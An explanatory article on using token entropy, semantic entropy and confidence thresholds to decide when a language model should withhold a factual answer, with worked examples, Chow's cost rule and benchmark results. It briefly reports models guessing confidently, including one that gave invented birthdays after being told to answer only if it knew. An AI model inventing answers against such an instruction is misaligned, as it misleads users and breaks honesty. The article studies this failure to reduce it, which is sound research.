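# Predictive entropy as a signal for when a language model should decline a factual question

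## How token entropy is computed and used to withhold an answer

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Asked for a fact, it will produce an answer whether or not its training supplied the fact, and its wrong answers tend to read as fluently as its right ones. Where a wrong answer does more harm than no answer, the people who run the system want a warning sign that is available as the model answers. The model already assigns a probability to every possible next token before writing each one, and the entropy of those probabilities measures how widely they spread. A system can compute this entropy and withhold the answer if it is above a chosen threshold.

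Abstention means withholding a model's answer or having the model write that it does not know. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) trace the study of predictors that may decline to answer back about sixty years and extend it to neural networks that label images. The discussion here covers only short factual answers that a language model gives from memory, with no search engine or document to consult.

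### From a question to a list of probabilities

Given the question "What is the capital of Australia?", a model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares models with vocabularies of between 32,768 and 151,936 tokens. The network uses the text so far to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Logits can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

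Suppose that only three tokens have logits high enough to matter: "Canberra" at 5.00, and "Sydney" and "Melbourne" at 2.11 each. This example treats each name as a single token, though real vocabularies may split them. The exponentials are about 148.4, 8.2 and 8.2, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05.

A decoding rule then picks a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, here "Canberra". Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "Sydney" would come up about one time in twenty. Either way, the model adds the chosen token to the text, computes a distribution for the next position, and repeats the process until it produces a token that marks the end.

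The temperature setting, T, directly changes the spread of the probabilities, because the system divides all the logits by T before applying softmax. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) explain in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that a temperature above 1 raises the entropy and a temperature near 0 puts all the probability on one option, while the most probable option stays the same. At T = 2 the three cities would have probabilities of about 0.68, 0.16 and 0.16. At T = 0.5 they would have 0.994, 0.003 and 0.003. The greedy answer is "Canberra" in every case, but the entropy is about twenty times higher at T = 2 than at T = 0.5, so an entropy figure means little without the temperature used to compute it. The examples below use T = 1, which leaves the logits unchanged.

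### Token entropy and the threshold rule

Token entropy is the entropy of the model's distribution over the next token at one position:

H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over the vocabulary, and H is in nats when the logarithm is natural. H is 0 if one token has all the probability, and log K if K tokens share it equally. A uniform distribution over a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens therefore has an entropy of about 11.9 nats.

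For the capital of Australia, "Canberra" contributes 0.90 × 0.105, or 0.095, and the other two cities contribute 0.05 × 2.996, or 0.150, each. The total is 0.39 nats. A harder question, such as the birthplace of a little-known painter, might give four towns first-token probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Their contributions are 0.367, 0.361, 0.322 and 0.230, and the entropy is 1.28 nats. These figures are easier to interpret after raising *e* to the power of H, which gives the number of equally likely options that would have the same entropy, about 1.5 for the capital and 3.6 for the birthplace.

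With a threshold of 1 nat, equivalent to about 2.7 equally likely options, the system answers "Canberra" and withholds the birthplace. The basic rule only compares entropy with the threshold. The best threshold depends on how harmful a wrong answer is compared with a missing one, and under some conditions it can be derived theoretically.

Entropy does not depend on which token has the high probability. If the model had put 0.90 on "Sydney" and 0.05 on "Canberra", the entropy would still be 0.39 nats and the system would give the wrong city. A threshold low enough to withhold this low-entropy error would also withhold every correct answer with the same or higher entropy.

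A simpler score is the probability of the most likely token, called the top probability. A higher top probability usually means lower entropy, but not always. A model that splits its probability evenly between two tokens has a top probability of 0.5 and an entropy of 0.69 nats. A model that gives one token 0.6 and spreads the remaining 0.4 evenly over forty others has a higher top probability but also a much higher entropy, 2.15 nats. A system that abstains when entropy exceeds 1 nat would answer in the first case and abstain in the second, while one that abstains when the top probability is below 0.55 would do the reverse.

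Gabriel and Wang, in *The First Token Knows*, use the first token that carries content, skipping spaces, punctuation and openings such as "Answer:". They keep the 100 most probable tokens at that position, rescale their probabilities to add up to one, and compute H. Their score is 1 − H / log 100, which is 0 when the probability is spread evenly over the 100 tokens and 1 when it is all on one token. On that scale the capital scores 0.91, the birthplace 0.72, and the 1-nat threshold becomes 0.78. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *When to Speak, When to Abstain*, compute token entropy at every step of an answer. Because the wording of the prompt also affects entropy, they compare each answer's token entropy with the entropy that the same prompt produces with placeholders in place of the question.

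### Reducing an answer of several tokens to one number

Most answers have more than one token, and each token has its own entropy. Suppose the painter's birthplace takes four tokens to write. The first has an entropy of 1.28 nats. It almost determines the rest of the name, so the other three have entropies of only 0.20, 0.10 and 0.06. The tokens the model chose had probabilities of 0.40, 0.95, 0.98 and 0.99. A system can combine these values into a single score in several ways.

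| Score | How to compute it | Value here | Under a 1-nat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token entropy | Entropy at the first token with content | 1.28 nats | Abstain |
| Maximum entropy | Highest token entropy in the answer | 1.28 nats | Abstain |
| Summed entropy | All token entropies added up | 1.64 nats | Abstain |
| Mean entropy | The sum divided by the number of tokens | 0.41 nats | Answer |
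| Sequence confidence | Geometric mean of the chosen tokens' probabilities | 0.78 | Needs its own threshold |

Mean entropy fails to flag the answer because three easy tokens bring down the average, masking the uncertainty at the one token that determines whether the answer is correct. First-token entropy can also miss uncertainty. If a model divides its probability between "New York" and "New Orleans", the first-token entropy is close to zero because both answers begin with "New". The uncertainty appears only at the second token, where the maximum token entropy would capture it.

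An experiment by Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, shows how much length alone can distort these scores. They had the model Gemma 4 answer 24 short factual questions, such as the colour of snow. Then they repeated each question with a meaningless count (1, 2, 3 and so on, up to 20,000 tokens) inserted before the same answer, and checked each time that the answer remained the model's own first choice. The count should not have changed the model's knowledge of the fact, but the summed negative log-probability of the tokens, which grows with length just as summed entropy does, kept rising. Mean entropy fell towards the low value typical of counting. The probability of the first token hardly changed.

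Sequence confidence, the main measure Huang and colleagues use, also depends on phrasing. One model answered in full sentences of about eleven tokens. For the geometric mean of eleven token probabilities to reach 0.95, their product must be at least 0.57, and filler words such as "The" or "is", with probabilities of 0.70 to 0.85, bring it below that. Only 13 of this model's wrong answers to 22,267 questions reached 0.95, while 1,473 reached the lower threshold of 0.80 that Huang and colleagues also tried.

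Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, averaged over tokens because harder tasks, especially programming, need longer answers, which would have confounded a sum. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, point out that averaging assumes long answers are no more uncertain than short ones. That assumption may be false for trivia questions with short reference answers, since a long reply can itself be a sign that the model has misunderstood the question. Which score works best has to be tested by experiment.

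### Entropy over whole answers and over meanings

The scores so far are each computed from a single answer. Predictive entropy, as used here, is the entropy of the model's distribution over all complete answers. Each possible answer *a* has a probability p(*a*), the product of its token probabilities, and the entropy is −Σ p(*a*) log p(*a*). There are too many possible answers to list, so researchers estimate the sum by sampling many answers to the same question at a temperature of 1 and averaging their negative log-probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues drew 200 answers per question.

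By the chain rule for entropy, predictive entropy equals the sum of the token entropies along an answer, averaged over the answers the model might give. Summing the token entropies along the greedy answer alone takes little compute, but it gives only a rough estimate because it leaves out the other answers the model might have given.

Papers use the term "predictive entropy" for different quantities. Braun and colleagues use "Predictive Entropy" for the mean of the token entropies, while *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) uses "next-token predictive entropy" for token entropy itself. A reader comparing results under that name should check which quantity the researchers computed.

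Both kinds of entropy wrongly count differences in wording as uncertainty. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate this with a question about the capital of France. If a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, the predictive entropy is 0.94 nats. If it answers "Paris" with 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, the entropy is the same, even though the model now names the right city 90% of the time. Merging the two phrasings of Paris into one answer with probability 0.9 lowers the entropy to 0.33 nats. With a threshold of 0.5 nats, the system would withhold the answer before merging and give it afterwards.

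Semantic entropy is entropy computed over meanings, after answers that mean the same thing are merged. To compute it, Kuhn and colleagues sample a set of answers and pass them in pairs to a much smaller language model trained to judge whether one statement implies another. Two answers count as the same if each implies the other in the context of the question, so the single word "Paris" can match a full sentence. They then add up the probabilities within each group and take the entropy over the groups. The grouping matched hand labels in 92.7% of TriviaQA cases, so it also introduces some error. The larger drawback is computing time. Kuhn and colleagues found that fewer than 20 samples often suffice, but even the ten samples that Gabriel and Wang drew for a related measure of agreement bring the total to eleven answers per question, compared with one for first-token entropy.

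### Judging a threshold

Suppose a model gets six of ten questions right, with entropies of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.4 nats, and four wrong, with entropies of 0.4, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.1 nats. Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers. Selective risk is the error rate among those answers, which Geifman and El-Yaniv define as the share of all questions that the system answers wrongly, divided by coverage. At a threshold of 1 nat, the system answers six questions and gets one wrong, so coverage is 60% and selective risk is 0.1 / 0.6, or 17%.

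| Threshold (nats) | Coverage | Selective risk | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 30% | 0% | 3 |
| 0.45 | 40% | 25% | 3 |
| 1.0 | 60% | 17% | 1 |
| 1.5 | 80% | 25% | 0 |
| None | 100% | 40% | 0 |

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold varies. It need not be smooth or rise steadily. In this example, lowering the threshold from 1.0 to 0.45 reduces coverage and increases selective risk, because it excludes two correct answers but keeps the wrong answer at 0.4 nats.

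A user can either fix the highest tolerable risk and maximise coverage, or fix the coverage and minimise risk, as *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) sets out. Someone who tolerates 20% errors in the ten-question example would choose the 1-nat threshold. Risk-coverage curves are also useful for comparing uncertainty scores. On the image collection ImageNet, Geifman and El-Yaniv found that one network, answering 60% of the time, had a 10% error rate when they thresholded its top probability and more than 20% when they thresholded a different score. The network made the same predictions in both cases, but the two scores ranked them differently, so the system withheld different ones.

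The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is a common summary of that ordering. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has lower entropy than a randomly chosen wrong one. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs, and the right answer has the lower entropy in 20 of them, so the AUROC is 20/24, or 0.83. An uninformative score gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1.

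Calibration, a separate property, is how closely a model's stated probabilities match how often it is right. In an example from Guo and colleagues, 80 of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers. If one bin holds 60 answers with an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.80, and another holds 40 with an average confidence of 0.55 and an accuracy of 0.50, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. Small differences in ECE between papers mean little because binning methods vary. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues use bins with equal numbers of predictions.

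A score can rank answers well and still be badly calibrated. Suppose a model is right half the time and gives a confidence of 0.99 to each right answer and 0.95 to each wrong one. Its AUROC is 1, and a threshold of 0.97 would remove every error and keep every right answer. But its average confidence is 0.97 while its accuracy is 0.50. A user who trusted these confidence values and set the threshold at 0.90, expecting at most one error in ten, would get one in two. A score can also be well calibrated but useless for ranking. A model that gives a confidence of 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 and no threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

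For abstention, a score mainly needs to rank answers correctly by how likely they are to be right. Geifman and El-Yaniv make the same point about top probability, which can serve this purpose without being a true probability of correctness. Entropy is measured in nats, so ECE applies to it only after fitting a function that converts entropy into a probability of being right. Even with good ranking, questions with known answers are needed to choose the entropy threshold above which the model should decline to answer.

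### The questions, the grading and the models

Two question sets recur throughout this research. One is *TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017), which contains about 95,000 questions and answers that quiz enthusiasts wrote for trivia websites. A typical question asks which 1961 commando film was inspired by the Dodecanese Campaign of the Second World War (*The Guns of Navarone*). The set includes documents for looking up the answers, but studies of abstention mostly leave the documents out and test the model's memory.

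PopQA is deliberately more obscure. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced this set of some 14,000 questions, generated from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Each fact links a subject to an object by one of 16 relationships, such as a film to its director, and a template turns the fact into a question. The dataset measures each subject's popularity by the monthly page views of its Wikipedia article. On the 4,000 least popular questions, the largest model in the study, a version of GPT-3, was right 19% of the time. Even a correct answer does not always imply knowledge, because models asked about the colour of something often reply with the most common answer, red, and are sometimes right.

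Gabriel and Wang tested three models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, which averaged 59% correct on TriviaQA and 24% on PopQA. A system that answered every question would therefore start with a selective risk of 41% on TriviaQA and 76% on PopQA, so the same reduction in risk in later results does not represent the same achievement on both sets.

Studies also differ in how they decide which answers are right. The PopQA study accepted a reply if any part of it exactly matched a listed answer, which favours long replies that mention several names. Joshi and colleagues accepted Wikipedia's alternative names for an answer. When they examined 100 replies that had been marked wrong, they still found three valid answers missing from the key and three more cases where the key itself had an error. Gabriel and Wang had another language model grade the replies using the list of accepted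 names.

Grading mistakes matter for entropy in particular, since a right answer marked wrong will often look like a low-entropy error. Huang and colleagues matched replies against all the names in Wikidata and had two annotators check 500 of the answers marked wrong with a sequence confidence of 0.95 or more. The annotators confirmed that 493 were plainly false. This check rules out bad grading as the main source of confident errors in that study, but it cannot detect wrong answers marked right because it covered only answers marked wrong.

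The last distinction is between base and post-trained models. A base model has learned only to predict text, so Huang and colleagues show it two questions with their answers (who wrote *1984*, what is the capital of France) and let it continue the pattern. A post-trained model has been trained further to follow instructions and can be asked directly. That further training often has several stages: imitating example answers, then learning to favour preferred answers over rejected ones, and sometimes reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result.

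Each training stage concentrates the probabilities. In one family of models built on Llama-3.1-8B, Huang and colleagues measured a first-token entropy of 3.625 for the base model, 2.818 after imitation, 2.150 after preference training and 1.936 after reinforcement learning, on the same questions. A threshold of 2.5 would be below the typical entropy after imitation but above it after preference training, so a threshold set on one model must be reset for its successor.

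## When theory justifies an entropy threshold

In 1970 C. K. Chow worked out how the penalties for errors and abstentions determine the best threshold for a pattern-recognition system that may abstain instead of classifying an input. Chow's threshold applies to the probability that an answer is right. Entropy can replace that probability only under certain conditions.

### The best rule for given costs

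Suppose a system earns 1 point for a right answer and 0 for abstaining, and loses *c* points for a wrong answer. If an answer has probability *q* of being right, giving it has an expected score of

q − c(1 − q) = (1 + c)q − c

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −*c*, and abstaining scores 0. An answer with probability *q* of being right has an expected score of *q* − *c*(1 − *q*), which is above 0 when *q* exceeds *c*/(1 + *c*). With *c* = 1 the threshold is 1/2, so the system should give an answer that has a 60% chance of being right, because its expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. With *c* = 2 the threshold rises to 2/3, and the system should withhold the same answer, because its expected score falls to 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. With *c* = 0 the threshold is 0, so any answer with some chance of being right is worth giving.

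One answer's score does not affect another's, so applying the rule to each question also maximises the expected total score. At any fixed coverage, answering the questions with the highest *q* also minimises selective risk.

The threshold limits the chance of error on every answer the system gives, so the average error rate is usually below that limit. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that accuracy on the answered questions is the average of *q* over them, so it cannot be below the threshold if every *q* is above it. Suppose *q* is 0.95 for half the questions and 0.70 for the other half. With c = 2, the system answers everything and is wrong 17.5% of the time. An operator who tolerates 20% errors overall would accept that result, but one who refuses any answer with more than a 20% chance of being wrong would decline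 half the questions. A cap on the overall error rate can therefore lead to a different threshold than a penalty for each error.

### Why most tests reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use this arithmetic to explain why models guess. Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", which makes *c* equal to 0. Some answer always has at least a small chance of being right, so guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining, however uncertain the model is. Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely reported benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an admission of ignorance may score lower than a fair reply with factual errors. Developers use scores on such tests to choose training data, methods and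 finished models, which favours models that guess.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the argument, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined 63.2%. o4-mini has the higher accuracy, but with a penalty of 1 for each error, its average score is −0.56 and GPT-5-mini's is −0.05. Under instructions that only right answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini almost stopped declining and reached 21.8% accuracy, against 20.2% for o4-mini, so its earlier deficit came from abstaining and not from having less knowledge.

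Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question. The model is told to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, a correct one earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. Substituting c = t/(1 − t) into Chow's formula gives a threshold of exactly *t*. The penalty is 1 for a target of 0.5, 3 for 0.75 and 9 for 0.9. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 0.75 target, but 2 is the penalty for a target of two-thirds.) Awarding *t* points for abstaining and 0 for an error creates the same incentives, because subtracting *t* from every score and dividing by 1 − t gives the original scores. Exams for people have used such rules, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT.

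If the question doesn't state the penalty for a wrong answer, a model that declines often will do best under some penalties and one that answers often will do best under others. If the question states the target *t*, the best policy at every target is to answer when *q* is above *t* and otherwise decline. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. An examiner can check it without access to the model's probabilities by comparing accuracy and error rates at several targets.

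In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested the idea on four commercial models using the SimpleQA questions. They also tested a safeguard in which the model writes two answers, judges whether they agree, and abstains if they do not.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with safeguard | Score at c = 1 | Score at c = 1 with safeguard | Score at c = 1, scoring stated, no safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
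| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The safeguard lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who competes on accuracy would reject it. But it raised every score when each error lost a point. Stating the scoring rule also raised every score, even without the safeguard. With stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, however, the models still answered too often without the safeguard, and all four scored below zero, worse than a system that never answers.

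### Objections to confidence targets

Wei Xing, a lecturer at the University of Sheffield, objects that users would abandon a chatbot that often declined to answer. Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* gives 30% of queries as a conservative estimate of how many it would decline. Xing also argues that the change could raise costs dramatically, according to Futurism's *Cure Worse Than the Disease*. The 30% is a weak forecast. The 2025 paper's figure of 20% is a hypothetical share of the birthdays in a training set, which is little guide to what users ask. The proposal also allows a target of 0, at which the model gives its best guess. The cost depends on the method. The two-answer safeguard needs three model calls per question, while token entropy comes from the single call that writes the answer.

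Kalai and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Users rarely state a confidence target, so a model that behaves well when told the penalty for errors may still guess when no penalty is stated. Sorting replies into right, wrong and abstaining leaves out how much harm an error does, though an invented weight limit for a lift matters more than an invented meaning for an acronym. The scheme also does not cover hedged answers or clarifying questions.

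A model may also fail to respond to a stated target. Wu and colleagues tried to train one model on many targets, but according to He and colleagues, its error rate hardly varied with the target. He and colleagues trace the failure to the training algorithm, which samples several replies to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose half the replies are wrong and half abstain, and abstaining earns 0. Whether the penalty for a wrong reply is 1 or 9, the rewards become −1 for wrong replies and +1 for abstentions. The division cancels the size of the penalty, which was the only part of the reward that depended on the target.

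He and colleagues removed the division and rescaled the rewards to keep training stable. As the target accuracy rose from 10% to 90%, their four-billion-parameter model's abstention rate rose from 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68% to 81%, averaged over eight benchmarks of mathematics, science and factual knowledge. At the highest target, accuracy was still nine points below the 90% requested.

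### Where entropy departs from the probability of being right

If every answer is a single token, each question has one right answer, and the model's top probability always equals the chance that its top answer is right, a system can apply Chow's rule directly to that probability. Entropy can rank the same questions differently, and the difference lowers the system's score even in this ideal case.

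Suppose a model gives two answers to one question a probability of 0.5 each, so the entropy is 0.69 nats. On another question, it gives one answer a probability of 0.8 and spreads the remaining 0.2 over twenty tokens at 0.01 each, so the entropy is 1.10 nats. With a threshold of 0.9 nats, the model answers the first question, where it has a 50% chance of being right, and declines the second, where it has an 80% chance.

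With c = 2, the expected score is −0.5 for answering the coin flip and 0.4 for answering the other question. Any entropy threshold high enough to admit the 80% answer also admits the coin flip, so the best expected score an entropy threshold can achieve on this pair is 0, by declining both. Under Chow's rule, the model answers only the second question and has an expected score of 0.4.

Entropy and top probability agree completely when only two answers are possible, as with a true-or-false question. If the top probability is *p*, the entropy is

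h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

With only one alternative answer, the entropy is h(p), which falls steadily as *p* rises from 0.5 to 1, so each entropy threshold matches exactly one probability threshold. If the model instead divides the remaining probability equally among *m* alternatives, the entropy is h(p) + (1 − p) log m. Entropy and probability still rank questions identically if *m* is the same for all of them. They disagree in the example because *m* is 1 for the coin flip and 20 for the other question.

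These formulas also give the range of top probabilities possible at a given entropy. For a top probability *p* of at least 0.5, entropy is lowest, at h(p), when one other token takes all the remaining probability, and highest when all the other tokens share it equally. So for any *t* of at least 0.5, a distribution with entropy below h(t) must have a top probability above *t*. The table applies this to a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, under the same ideal assumptions.

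| Penalty *c* | Answer if *q* exceeds | Answering is certainly best below | Abstaining is certainly best above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 nats | 6.66 nats |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.64 nats | 4.61 nats |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.56 nats | 3.55 nats |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.33 nats | 1.52 nats |

An entropy between the two limits is compatible with either decision. A cautious operator could use the lower limit as the threshold and never give an answer that Chow's rule would withhold, but the system would also decline some answers that the rule would allow. With c = 2, the threshold would be 0.64 nats, and the system would decline the 80% answer, which has an entropy of 1.10 nats. The upper limits assume an extreme case, in which the model spreads the remaining probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary. Measurements are needed to show how often the two scores disagree on real questions.

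### Missing knowledge and other sources of entropy

A model may lack the fact that a question asks for. If it has no information about a person's birthday, for example, it might give all 365 dates similar probabilities, with an entropy of about 5.9 nats. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates.

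Kalai and colleagues also estimate how often a base model should fail in this way. Where facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays, a model cannot infer a fact that it has not learned. Alan Turing used the share of a sample made up of items that occur exactly once to estimate how much remains unseen. Kalai and colleagues use this estimate to prove that a base model's error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear once, minus corrections for sample size, the number of possible answers and miscalibration. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear once, a well-calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The result applies to what a base model generates, and a system can still withhold the answer. For this reason, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* says that hallucinations are not inevitable.

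Entropy is also high when a question has several right answers. Asked to name one of Google's founders, a model might give Larry Page and Sergey Brin a probability of 0.5 each. The entropy is 0.69 nats, the same as for the coin flip, but either answer is right. A model asked for any chemical element could spread its probability evenly over all 118 and reach 4.77 nats without any risk of error. Top probability is just as misleading here, and semantic entropy does not help, since Page and Brin are answers with different meanings. An ambiguous question has a similar effect. Kalai and colleagues mention a user who asks about phones and means landlines, while the model assumes mobile phones. Asking which kind the user meant would be more helpful than declining.

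The remaining source of entropy is wording. Semantic entropy counts "Paris" and "It's Paris" as one answer, but token entropy does not, so it rises whenever the possible phrasings begin with different tokens.

Raw token entropy rises when a model lacks the knowledge to answer, when a question has several right answers, and when an answer can be worded in several ways. Only the first is a reason to decline a factual question. A question with a single right answer and a prompt that asks for a one-word reply remove most of the entropy from the other two, so token entropy should be a better guide on quiz questions than on open-ended requests.

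### Why a base model might be calibrated over meanings

Chow's rule requires a probability that matches how often the model is right, and next-token training does not explicitly optimize for one. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, argue that base models acquire it anyway when it is measured over meanings. For each question, they sample 50 answers at a temperature of 1 and group those that mean the same. The largest group's share of the answers is the model's semantic confidence. The model is semantically calibrated if, among the questions where this share is 70%, the largest group is right 70% of the time. With c = 2, a system could then apply Chow's rule by giving the most common answer whenever it makes up more than two-thirds of the samples.

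The argument starts from a base model's training loss, cross-entropy, which is the average negative log-probability the model gives to the text that comes next. Suppose that on questions where the largest group has 70% of the probability, that group is right only 60% of the time. Scaling the group down to 60% and everything else up from 30% to 40% would raise the loss by log(0.7/0.6), or 0.154 nats, on the 60% of questions where the group is right. It would lower the loss by log(0.4/0.3), or 0.288 nats, on the other 40%, for an average drop of about 0.023 nats. A simple adjustment would therefore reduce a miscalibrated model's loss, and training should already have found it.

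Nakkiran and colleagues prove part of this argument and conjecture the rest. They consider adjustments that raise or lower the largest group as a whole by an amount that depends only on its share. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment would reduce its loss, and that it is close to calibrated if and only if these adjustments could reduce its loss only slightly.

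The theory relies on the assumption, which has not been fully proven, that training a base model finds every reduction in loss that is easy for the network to learn. An earlier theorem by Błasiok and colleagues supports the weaker claim that if small networks can represent a set of adjustments to a model's predictions, those adjustments would do little to reduce the loss of a somewhat larger trained network. The assumption must also hold on each set of test questions separately, since a model could be well calibrated on average over its training text but poorly calibrated on trivia.

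Some adjustments are easier than others. A model writes one token at a time, so to make every "Paris" answer less likely, it has to change the probabilities of the first token, before it has written any answer. Let *g* be the probability that the answer will fall in the largest group (here, the "Paris" answers) if a given token comes next. To bring the group from 70% to 60%, the model must multiply each token's probability by 1 − 0.357*g* and then rescale the results to add up to one. The multiplier is 0.643 for a token that guarantees a "Paris" answer, 0.82 for one that leads to a "Paris" answer half the time, and 1 for one that rules it out.

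Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit can make this correction at every token if it receives *g* and the group's initial share. So a network that can easily compute those quantities can also represent the correction. Part of the conjecture is that the network will learn this correction during training.

The resulting condition is that the model must be able to predict, from the question alone, how its own answers will divide among meanings. Researchers can check this without an answer key, because the model does not have to predict the right answer.

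### Tests of the theory

The theory implies that base models should be calibrated when they answer directly, because they can usually predict from the question what kinds of answer they will give. Preference training and reinforcement learning may break calibration because they do not minimise cross-entropy. Reasoning before answering may also break it, because the model cannot predict its final answer until it has worked through the problem. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration in these last two cases, but it does not rule it out.

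Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 experiments on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from TriviaQA, SimpleQA and two sets of mathematics problems. Almost all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, whether they replied in a word or a full sentence. Size made little difference, and even models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated. Small models answered fewer questions correctly, but on the questions they got wrong, the largest group of equivalent answers made up a correspondingly smaller share of their samples.

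Many post-trained models were overconfident. The most informative comparison follows Mistral-7B through its later training. The model stayed fairly well calibrated after learning to imitate example answers, which still minimises cross-entropy, but its calibration became much worse after preference training. Both stages teach the model to follow instructions, but only preference training abandons the original loss. The comparison therefore supports the explanation better than one between base and post-trained models would, although it covers only one model lineage.

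The prediction about reasoning held on the mathematics problems. Base models that reasoned first were underconfident. On the simpler problems, their most common answer was almost always right but made up a much smaller share of the samples. Post-trained models that reasoned were underconfident on the simpler problems and overconfident on the harder ones. Nakkiran and colleagues did not test reasoning on TriviaQA or SimpleQA, so any claim about its effect on recalled facts is an extrapolation.

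They also tested the proposed mechanism more directly. They added a small set of trainable weights to each of five Qwen2.5 base models and trained these weights to predict the distribution of the model's own final answers from a mathematics question alone. Where the prediction was good, the original model was also well calibrated. Both were poor when the models reasoned before answering, and when the smallest model answered in full sentences. The correlation rests on 15 points, one for each combination of five models and three answer styles, all from one set of mathematics problems that included no factual questions.

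The theory also suggests why language models differ from image classifiers, some of which are badly overconfident. Developers of language models stop training before the loss on unseen text rises, whereas developers of image classifiers care about the error rate and often keep training while the loss on unseen images gets worse.

Even for base models, calibration depends on the questions resembling the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, where a model may repeat a popular falsehood with high confidence. Calibration also holds only on average across a set of questions.

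Semantic calibration matches accuracy to the largest group's share of the samples only on average, whereas semantic entropy also depends on how the other answers divide. Suppose the largest group has 80% of the samples. The model could be right on 70% of such questions when the other answers agree with one another, and on 90% when they scatter. If the two cases are equally common, the model is perfectly calibrated on these questions, but its low-entropy answers are less reliable than its high-entropy ones. Calibrating the whole distribution would prevent this, but Nakkiran and colleagues consider that too much to expect because it would require far more adjustments than a model can learn. For a base model answering directly, theory therefore supports a threshold on the share of the most common answer more strongly than one on the semantic entropy of the same samples.

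## Scoring recorded answers: how well entropy separates right from wrong

There are theoretical reasons to expect higher entropy on wrong answers, but they don't establish how much higher. The simplest way to measure the difference is to record a model's answers to questions whose correct answers are known, grade them, and compare the entropy of the right and wrong ones. Most studies of this kind report the result as an AUROC.

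These studies withhold no answers, so they measure only how well a score ranks the answers. An operator cannot tell from an AUROC where to put the threshold or how many errors will remain. Two scores with the same AUROC can also differ at the low-entropy end of the ranking, which matters most to a cautious operator. One may give a few wrong answers the lowest entropy, so that they pass any threshold, while the other mixes up right and wrong answers only in the middle of the ranking.

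### An early test and a doubt about larger models

Kadavath and colleagues expected that a model would keep giving the same answer if it knew it, and invent a different one each time if it didn't. To test this, they estimated predictive entropy from the 200 answers they had sampled for each question. On TriviaQA, their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, had lower average entropy on the questions it got right. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, lower entropy also went with more working programs.

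Kadavath and colleagues then compared models of different sizes, starting at 800 million parameters. On HumanEval, the AUROC of predictive entropy fell as the models grew. Larger models solved harder problems, but they often wrote several different programs that all worked, so their entropy was high even on problems they could solve. Kadavath and colleagues concluded that predictive entropy is not a robust measure of whether a model can answer correctly, especially for larger models.

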